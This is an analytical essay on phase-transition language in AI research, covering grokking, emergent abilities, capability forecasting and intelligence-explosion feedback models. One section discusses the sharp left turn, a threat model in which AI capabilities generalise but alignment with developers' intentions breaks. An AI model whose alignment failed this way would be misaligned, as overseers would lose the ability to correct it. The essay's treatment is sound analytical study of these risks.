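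All of these checks require data from more than one model size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a phase transition in a small model trained on Shakespeare. Several statistics of the model's vocabulary shifted together early in training, as its output went from fragments to whole words. This may be a real reorganisation of the model, but the experiment used only one model size, so it could not have distinguished a transition from a smooth crossover.

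### Grokking put to the test

Grokking is a network's late change from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic. After about 1,000 training steps, a network got all its training examples right but almost none of the new ones. It began to improve on new examples only after roughly 100,000 steps, and was nearly perfect on them by a million.

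Researchers soon called this a phase transition, often based on one steep curve. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to test the claim as a physicist would. To do so, they needed one quantity to serve as the system's size and another to serve as its order parameter.

Bi and colleagues trained networks to add on a clock with p hours, where p is a prime number. With 53 hours, 50 + 10 = 7. Such a clock has p² possible sums, or 2,809 when p is 53 and 63,001 when p is 251. They used p as the system's size and f, the fraction of the sums that a network saw in training, as the control parameter. They kept the network's design fixed because a wider or deeper network would be a different system, not a larger version of the same one.

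Bi and colleagues calculated their order parameter from activity inside the network rather than from its test score. The network turns each sum into a list of 128 numbers, and these lists can vary in many directions or mainly in a few. Earlier work had suggested that a network that groks reorganises the lists so that they vary mainly in a few directions. To measure this, they divided the variation in the five strongest directions by the variation in all the rest and took the natural logarithm. The result is 0 if the five directions hold half the variation, and about 2.2 if they hold 90 per cent.

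The main experiment covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. Each combination had 50 runs, for a total of 6,500 for addition alone. The 50 runs used the same data but different random seeds, which determine a network's initial weights and other chance features of training.

Addition passed all three checks. The change in the order parameter was broad for small primes and steeper for large ones. The Binder curves crossed near f = 0.39, with no significant drift as p grew. Bi and colleagues measured fluctuations by the variation among the 50 runs, and compared two formulas for how the peak in that variation depends on p. One was a power law, which grows without limit, and the other levelled off, as the peak would in a smooth crossover. They compared the formulas using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor fit and additional adjustable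 constants. Both formulas had two constants, so their scores differed only because of fit. The power law scored better by 11.4 points, and statisticians usually take a lead of more than 10 as strong support.

Bi and colleagues then repeated the checks near the boundary, with six primes up to 397 and eleven fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. The crossings were closer together, the estimated boundary was 0.418, and the power law's lead grew to 16.8 points.

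| Check | What would have counted against a transition | Result, first grid | Result, near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing point of the curves | Crossings that drift with size | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | A wider spread on closer inspection | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC lead of the power law over levelling off | A lead for levelling off | 11.4 | 16.8 |

This is good evidence, but the power law was shown to fit better than only one formula for levelling off, and a different one might fit better. The largest prime is less than eight times the smallest, so the fluctuations could still level off at larger sizes. The boundary also moved by 0.028 between the two grids, which is more than the spread on the finer grid. The first grid had no fractions between 0.40 and 0.50, so the shift is probably due to resolution, though the second grid also used larger primes.

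Whether the transition is first-order or continuous remains open. The Binder curves for the two largest primes dipped below zero, which suggests a first-order transition. But a first-order transition should also split the runs near the boundary into two groups, and they formed only one.

All four questions have answers when "phase transition" is applied to this small network and this kind of task. The quantity is the order parameter, the law is the way the curves cross and the fluctuations grow, the range is the set of primes tested, and the failure conditions are explicit. The crossing point of 0.39 does not carry over even to similar tasks. In the original sweeps, the curves crossed at about 0.47 for subtraction and about 0.43 for multiplication.

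Most people who call grokking a phase transition mean the late jump in accuracy during a single run. Bi and colleagues instead varied the amount of data and measured networks at the end of training, so they found a boundary between amounts of data. Knowing that boundary isn't enough to predict when accuracy will jump during a run, just as knowing the freezing point of water isn't enough to predict how long a pond will take to freeze.

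### Other accounts of grokking

Several rival accounts also borrow from physics. Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel modelled a two-layer network in which a memorising state competes with a generalising one. According to Hong and Hong's summary, the two states exchange stability in a first-order transition with hysteresis. Another group has compared grokking to the slow settling of glass.

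*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) compares grokking to sandpiles and earthquakes, which reach the brink of a large cascade without anyone tuning them. Wang measured how the largest cascade of changes in a network grows as a power of the number of weights. The exponent rose from 0.90 before the network learned the task to 1.20 afterwards. But the task had only four examples, which were used for both training and testing, so the experiment could not show grokking's delay between memorising and generalising. Wang cites a companion study as evidence of the delay.

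Other researchers have explained grokking without physics, by analyzing the internals of trained networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues found measures inside the network that improve gradually before its test score does. This doesn't contradict Bi and colleagues, because steady progress within one training run is compatible with a sharp boundary in the amount of data. But anyone who says that grokking "is" a phase transition needs to specify which account they mean, because the accounts differ on whether there is hysteresis, or even a transition.

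### Sudden abilities in large models

Most talk of phase transitions in AI is about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and called the change a phase transition. A standard example is adding three-digit numbers. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent, according to figures repeated in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025).

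*Emergence* (2025), a review of emergence across the sciences, describes "phase transition" as "more than just a physics metaphor" and credits Wei and colleagues with making the term rigorous. Their definition is clear, but it differs from the one physicists use. Their graphs use model size as the control parameter and have no separate size that a physicist could increase to check whether the crossing point stays the same.

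The threshold also varies between models. GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion, with more than four times as much training computation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data may lower it. The boiling point of water also varies, but engineers can look it up for any pressure. Nobody has a similar table showing when language models will begin to do arithmetic. This is also a problem for laws that use training computation as a threshold.

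*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose a task needs ten correct tokens in a row, each token has the same chance of being right, and errors are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is then the chance of getting one token right, raised to the tenth power.

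| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of perfect answers goes from 11 to 60 per cent. The improvement looks like a leap if only perfect answers count, but counting wrong tokens shows a steady decline in errors. A small test makes the leap look even more abrupt, because a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of a perfect answer would most likely score zero on 100 questions and seem to lack the ability altogether.

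Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, improvement became smooth. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the correct option highest and none otherwise. They admit that errors aren't independent, but their simple formula still reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

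The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and had seen this in six BIG-Bench tasks, where the models' prediction error fell while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because it didn't predict when scores would jump.

Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* doesn't justify its suggestion that readers could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed". A December 2023 blog post, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher but who clears a one-metre hurdle only after reaching a certain height. If the hurdle is what matters, the sudden success is real. Similarly, a program with one wrong line may not run at all, and that includes a program that attacks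 a computer. Someone who knows the steps in a task and can measure success at each one may be able to forecast the sudden success, but the post points out that often nobody knows how to divide a task into steps until a model has solved it.

### Chance and attention

Surveys such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still present both views. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that some discontinuities remain when the metric is changed, and more recent experiments have begun to explain why.

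*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines the role of chance in apparent jumps in capability. Researchers usually train one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums fairly well and one that could hardly do them. The share of models in the successful group rose gradually with size, but a graph with one model per size can jump when a model and the next larger one fall in different groups.

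Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method had not created them. They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion weights when they reset part of its last layer 80 times and retrained it after each reset. Some of the retrained copies relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and others didn't. All copies of a model three times as large relearned this when retrained on the same data.

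At a size where half of all runs succeed, two laboratories that follow the same recipe have an even chance of getting opposite results. Both could report their results honestly and still publish graphs with different thresholds. This fits neither side of the older dispute, because individual models do differ sharply, but the size at which one graph jumps is partly due to chance. There is still a real threshold at a smaller size, since the successful group appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

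Attention heads are the parts of a language model that select which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied them in the Pythia models, a public family with many saved versions from each training run. The study used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds each. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then most of it again, and had to continue it. Every run at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some runs at smaller sizes never did, and the runs that learned it did so at different points in training.

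When a model did learn the task, the probability it gave to the right answer jumped between one saved version and the next. At the same point, its attention, which had been spread almost evenly, became concentrated on the relevant earlier tokens. To test whether this shift caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the later version's attention patterns into the earlier version. Changing up to 16 attention heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the obstacle had been learning which tokens to attend to.

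This change is abrupt on a continuous measure and has a known mechanism. Calling it a phase transition adds little beyond suggesting a test like the one Bi and colleagues ran. Nobody has yet reported such a test for these tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues also object to the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, they argue, a property is emergent when it allows a new and shorter description that still makes good predictions. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict its flow without tracking individual molecules. Abruptness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense, and a leap in a test score doesn't show that anything inside the model has reorganised into a simpler form. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to show that, and they would need a control parameter and an order parameter to claim a phase transition.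 By this standard, grokking is a better candidate for emergence than most of the abilities that popularised the term.

### Whether a transition comes without warning

People who write about AI safety care about phase transitions mainly because such transitions seem to imply that larger models might acquire dangerous capabilities "without warning", a fear that Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

In 2022, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave an influential argument for expecting surprises, from which Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition of emergence. Steinhardt builds on "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of simple parts follow principles that nobody would guess from the parts. For example, machine learning became practical only when storage got cheap, and deep neural networks only when computers got fast.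 If scale has broken past trends, then extrapolating from the past should lead us to expect more broken trends. Steinhardt reserves "phase transition" for sharp changes, but the argument also applies to gradual ones. Its four main examples show that such changes happen, but not how often, since Steinhardt picked them and admits that the choice may be biased.

Some phase transitions come with warning signs. Near a continuous transition, fluctuations grow, and in some fluids they scatter so much light that the fluid turns milky. A first-order transition can come with much less warning, as when supercooled water suddenly freezes. So a writer who infers "no warning" from "phase transition" has assumed a particular kind of transition, and even for grokking nobody knows which kind it is.

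Researchers have found early warnings of new abilities in small models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer language models that differed only in their seeds and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated passage. A model can't do this until one of its attention heads learns to attend to the previous token. Howe's rule raised an alarm when that head formed, typically 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15 per cent of the run. The model's average error was just as accurate at ranking the runs by when the ability appeared, but it gave only about 50 steps of notice.

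Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language, and there were no false alarms in runs that could not develop the ability. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came about 84 per cent of the way to the ability's appearance. Changing the training settings altered the number of steps between the alarm and the ability but had little effect on this proportion.

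Howe also designed a language to make the rule fail, in which looking at the previous token is useful for something else. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. Also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. A forecaster therefore has to know quite precisely how an ability works before it exists, which is possible for repetition but hardly possible for something like planning a cyberattack.

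The work on random seeds suggests a cruder way to get warning, which doesn't require knowing the mechanism. If a fifth of the runs at some size would acquire an ability, a developer who trained ten models of that size would have an 89 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A developer who trained only one would probably miss it and might be surprised when a larger model had it. Training a leading model ten times would be far too expensive, but developers could do this with smaller models.

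Bengio and colleagues write that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. Their example is that models got much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That improvement came from a change in how people used the model and didn't require a larger one, so a tester who had tried the right prompt earlier would have found the ability earlier. A developer can therefore be surprised by a capability without any threshold in scale, because nobody had yet tried the right prompt.

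### Whether it can be reversed

Phase transitions in physics are usually reversible. Steam condenses, and iron becomes magnetic again when it cools below 770°C. Transitions with hysteresis can still be reversed, but along a different path.

Language models can lose abilities too. Howe found that, late in training, the smallest Pythia model tested, with 70 million weights, partly lost its ability to recognise repeated passages. The score of its best attention head for this fell from 0.93 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues report that average accuracy on a counting task fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded.

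Developers also keep earlier versions of their models, so they can go back to one if a new version turns out to have a dangerous ability. They can't take back stolen weights or undo harm already done. Those are good reasons to worry about irreversibility, but they apply just as much to an ability that developed slowly.

### Whether everything changes at once

Iron loses its magnetism at 770°C but stays solid until about 1,540°C. A phase transition changes the order parameter and whatever depends on it, but may leave much else unchanged.

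The abilities that Wei and colleagues collected also first appeared at different amounts of training computation. In the following examples, the largest amount is about 28,000 times the smallest.

| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Training computation, in arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA, 40 million weights | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
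| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Truthful answers to questions that invite common errors | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Eight-digit addition comes before three-digit addition, which a person would not expect. This happens because the tiny model had special training and wrote out its working. Bengio and colleagues similarly call capabilities "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at easier ones. If many abilities each appear suddenly but at different scales, their average can rise smoothly, much as the success rate did across random seeds.

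The best-known argument that many things will change together is the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point work well enough far outside the situations they were trained in to reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, do. Soares argues that their capabilities will then carry over to the new situations but their alignment with their developers' intentions will not. In a later post, Soares adds that the turn would probably break many existing alignment properties at once.

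Soares's argument relies more on a comparison with human evolution than with physics. Humans became far more capable in a very short time by evolutionary standards. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope replies that this happened for reasons specific to evolution. Genes pass on almost nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, so when humans began to pass knowledge on through culture, they could suddenly accumulate knowledge that used to be lost with each generation. Pope thinks AI training has no similar sudden gain to make, because each round already builds directly on what the last one learned. If Pope is right, the main cause of the jump in human capabilities is absent from AI training and the evolutionary argument fails, though Soares's conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

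Smooth progress so far does not show whether a sharp turn is coming. In the comments on *Sharp left turn discourse*, one participant expects capabilities to keep improving fairly smoothly, which would let developers learn from each generation of models before building the next. Another objects, in an admittedly uncharitable paraphrase, that this amounts to saying a sharp turn will never happen because none has happened yet. The objection has some merit, since warming water from 20 to 60 degrees does not reveal its boiling point. But it would apply equally after any amount of smooth progress, so it gives no reason to expect a turn.

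Soares doesn't name a quantity that would jump or the level at which it would jump, and presents the prediction in that post as a summary rather than an argument. The sharp left turn is currently an assumption in the sense of the four questions. It could become a prompt if someone chose two measures in advance and recorded both for each new generation of models. One would track how well models handle unfamiliar tasks, and the other how well they follow their developers' intentions on those same tasks. A sudden rise in the first measure and a fall in the second would support Soares, while a sudden rise in the first without a fall in the second would count against the idea that alignment predictably gets left behind.

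## Feedback, chain reactions and explosions

AI progress could also speed up greatly without any threshold in model size. AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors, and better successors can do more of it. People who write about AI risk call this a feedback loop, and some expect it to run away like a nuclear chain reaction and end in an "intelligence explosion". That is a much stronger claim than the existence of a feedback loop, and it needs separate evidence.

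### Gain and delay

A system has feedback when its output returns to it as input. Negative feedback opposes the original change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Positive feedback adds to the original change, as when a microphone picks up a singer's amplified voice from a nearby loudspeaker and sends it back to be amplified again.

Engineers describe such a loop by its gain and its delay. The gain is the strength of the returning signal divided by its strength at the start of the trip, and the delay is the time the trip takes. A positive feedback loop grows faster and faster only if its gain is above 1. Suppose a cough reaches the microphone with strength 1. With a gain of 0.5, the total settles at 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2. With a gain of 0.9, it settles at 10. With a gain of exactly 1, every trip adds the same amount, so the sound builds steadily. With a gain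 of 1.1, the fiftieth return is 117 times as strong as the cough, and the howl gets louder until the amplifier reaches its limit.

In this example, the delay determines the pace but not which of these happens. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the volume would rise in steps about a tenth of a second apart. In AI research, each cycle of the loop may take months or years.

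Evidence that AI helps to build better AI shows only that the feedback gain is above zero, which is true of many technologies. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the existence of a feedback loop does not establish how quickly AI will improve, because computing power, data, the pace of experiments and human decisions may all limit the process.

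### The multiplication factor

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it usually releases two or three neutrons. Some escape, other materials absorb some, and the rest split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. When k is exactly 1, the reactor is "critical", which is the normal operating state of a power station, although the word sounds alarming.

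In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first artificial reactor with a k of about 1.0006, so each generation of fissions was about 0.06 per cent larger than the last. At that rate, the reactor's power took about 1,155 generations to double. It doubled roughly every two minutes, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Most neutrons caused the next fission within about a thousandth of a second, but a small fraction, fewer than 1 in 100, came out of the fission fragments seconds later and raised the average about a hundredfold. Without these delayed neutrons, the power would have doubled in about a second, too fast for a person to adjust the control rods by hand.

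The statistician I. J. Good applied the idea of an explosion to AI in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good's argument establishes a feedback loop but not its gain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to the word "unquestionably" because progress may still slow if ideas become harder to find or another input runs short.

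Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, extended Good's argument and popularised the name "recursive self-improvement" for the loop. In a 2008 essay, he used Fermi's reactor to ask whether each self-improvement would trigger an average of 0.9994 further improvements or 1.0006. The physicists had built their pile layer by layer, and its behaviour changed when k passed 1. AI research might similarly advance step by step and then run away at machine speed. The comparison identifies the right quantity, but Yudkowsky had no measurement to show whether it would be above or below 1.

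*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI advances, which researchers could try to measure. It is the gain in research productivity that an advance passes on to the next system, divided by how much harder the advance makes the next one to find. Suppose a small advance could make AI research 10 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain survives testing and reaches the next system, and the next advance becomes 4 per cent harder to find. The reproduction number is then 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. If the number is above 1, the effect of an advance grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect fades.

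In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or more chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because they increase the gain and the added difficulty in the same proportion. Progress can therefore be fast below the threshold and slow above it, so a steep curve on a benchmark doesn't show that the loop has become self-amplifying. Delay also limits how fast the loop can grow. If each development cycle takes six months and the reproduction number is 1.25, the effect of an advance takes just over three cycles, or about 19 months, to double, however much money a company spends.

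### A model of AI research

Most recent estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

rate of progress = δ × effort^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, which researchers usually measure as efficiency. If new software gets the same results from half the computation, A has doubled. Effort is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its rate of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as A rises. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last.

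Suppose AI systems do all the research. When efficiency, A, doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Burtsev's reproduction number equals r when research is fully automated and there is no delay.

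The table shows how many months each successive doubling takes if β is 1 and the first takes six months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives six months for language models, a compromise between estimates of about eight months for training them and four for running them.

| | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
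| Constant number of human researchers, no AI help | 96 | 3,072 | 6,138 |
| Full automation, r = 0.8 | 10.4 | 20.9 | 121 |
| Full automation, r = 1 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Full automation, r = 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 35 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In a loop with an r of 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but all ten still happen within ten years. The same human researchers would need more than five centuries without AI help. Real companies would shorten that time by hiring more researchers, but the comparison shows that a loop below the threshold can still have a large effect.

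When r is 1, growth is exponential, like that of the neutron population in a reactor with k above 1. When r is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which never happens in a chain reaction with a constant k, even in a bomb. The nuclear comparison therefore understates the acceleration that the equation gives for r above 1. If we extend the last row past ten doublings, it reaches infinitely many after 46 months, so the equation must fail before then.

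Ord points out that an equation about efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. In such an equation, enough weak researchers are equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls this implausible because it implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

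### Estimates of the returns to research

AI systems don't yet do all AI research, so researchers have to infer r from the past. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who wrote published papers. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1.

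Tadepalli compares a new estimate with several earlier ones, including one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess programs.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
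| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

Tadepalli's figure depends heavily on a few uncertain inputs. It combines a roughly 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency with 2.4-fold yearly growth in staff at leading AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. With the same growth in staff, these estimates give an r of about 0.5 to 2.7.

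Chan and colleagues describe several possible biases in the estimates. Software improved while companies were rapidly buying more chips, and some improvements work well only at large scale, so r would have been lower if chips had been scarce. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r. Economists have also checked the underlying equation mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, which is much slower than growth in an intelligence explosion.

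The speed of an explosion depends on λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and if the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both describe λ as at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. If we keep the same r but set λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

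Tadepalli's own model allows for research tasks that AI can't do. It separates capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of a given number of chips on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and gains no extra labour. Self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above 1 on both.

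Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency. To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew values for six inputs at random 200,000 times, and an explosion followed in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The draws are more useful for showing what to measure next. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

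### Whether chips hold back the loop

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the AI researchers. A company with a million AI researchers and the same number of chips might find most of the researchers waiting for results. Tadepalli's model leaves this problem out, so we can't use the 49 per cent figure to judge how serious it is.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies shift towards one input when it gets cheaper relative to another. Extra labour can largely make up for a lack of computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but progress stalls without more chips if it is below 1. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, computing power and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic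 and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

In the first of Whitfill and Wu's two models, research depends on total computing power. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so AI labour could replace chips fairly easily. In the second, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra labour would be almost useless without more experiments. The same data support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. Much depends on how reliably small experiments predict results in large models.

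The data are also weak. Lacking anything better, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for OpenAI in the same year, which put experiments at 90 per cent of research and development computing and final training runs at only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would not by itself distort the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

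At an elasticity of exactly 1, between these extremes, the loop still accelerates provided r exceeds 1 divided by labour's share of research spending, by Whitfill and Wu's formula. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts researchers' salaries at roughly a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research spending is also a third, r must be above 3, which is higher than all the central estimates in the table.

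Companies can also buy more chips, and better AI may bring in the money to do so. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the technological one. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation of the others advances fast enough. The date marks where the equations break down and is not a forecast, but the result shows that a loop too weak to accelerate by itself might do so when combined with another. The economic loop has a longer delay, because factories take years to build.

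### How far automation has got

Chan and colleagues report how quickly AI companies are handing their own research over to AI systems. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent by May 2026. The share of research and development work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Models still fail at some of this work. GPT-6, for example, can't solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

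According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. If AI systems become as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, those chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

Besides harder ideas and scarce chips, Chan and colleagues list other things that could still slow this workforce down, including a shortage of training data, tasks that are hard to automate and steps that simply take time. A large training run can take three months or more, and extra researchers don't shorten it unless they find a more efficient way to train. Developers can work around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, but nobody knows how much improvement that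 can bring.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the current strength of the feedback loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to measure AI capability. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude models gained 16 points, and Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their work about fourfold. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the actual gain per point would be even smaller.

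That 9 per cent is an average, however, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising. If the first ten points raised productivity by half and the last six produced the rest of the fourfold gain, each of those six would have raised it by about 18 per cent. In that case, the average could stay below the threshold for some time after the loop had crossed it. Comparing researchers' productivity with two successive models would be a better test.

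### The population curve of 1960

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. According to Shendruk (2026), *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past world population and found that growth had been accelerating. The curve is a hyperbola, with population almost exactly proportional to 1 divided by the time left until a fixed date, when it would become infinite. Each doubling therefore takes half the remaining time. The next doubling would take about 33 years from 1960, about five years from 2016, and about five months from the end of 2025.

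The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that von Foerster's paper gave an error of five and a half years either way. But the curve had serious reasoning behind it. Bacteria with unlimited food grow exponentially, and Hart (2026) explains in *News just in* that, according to the paper, human populations would grow even faster because people can think. More people have more ideas, and better ideas allow the Earth to support more people. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the same kind of growth has now returned as a hypothesis about software.

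Shendruk finds that the curve, a forecast from 1960, matched the real population until the 1990s. For 2020 it implies more than 25 billion people, but there were fewer than 8 billion. As people became richer and better educated, they had fewer children, so new technology stopped producing more people. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, soon after the paper came out, but the total took decades to diverge clearly from the curve.

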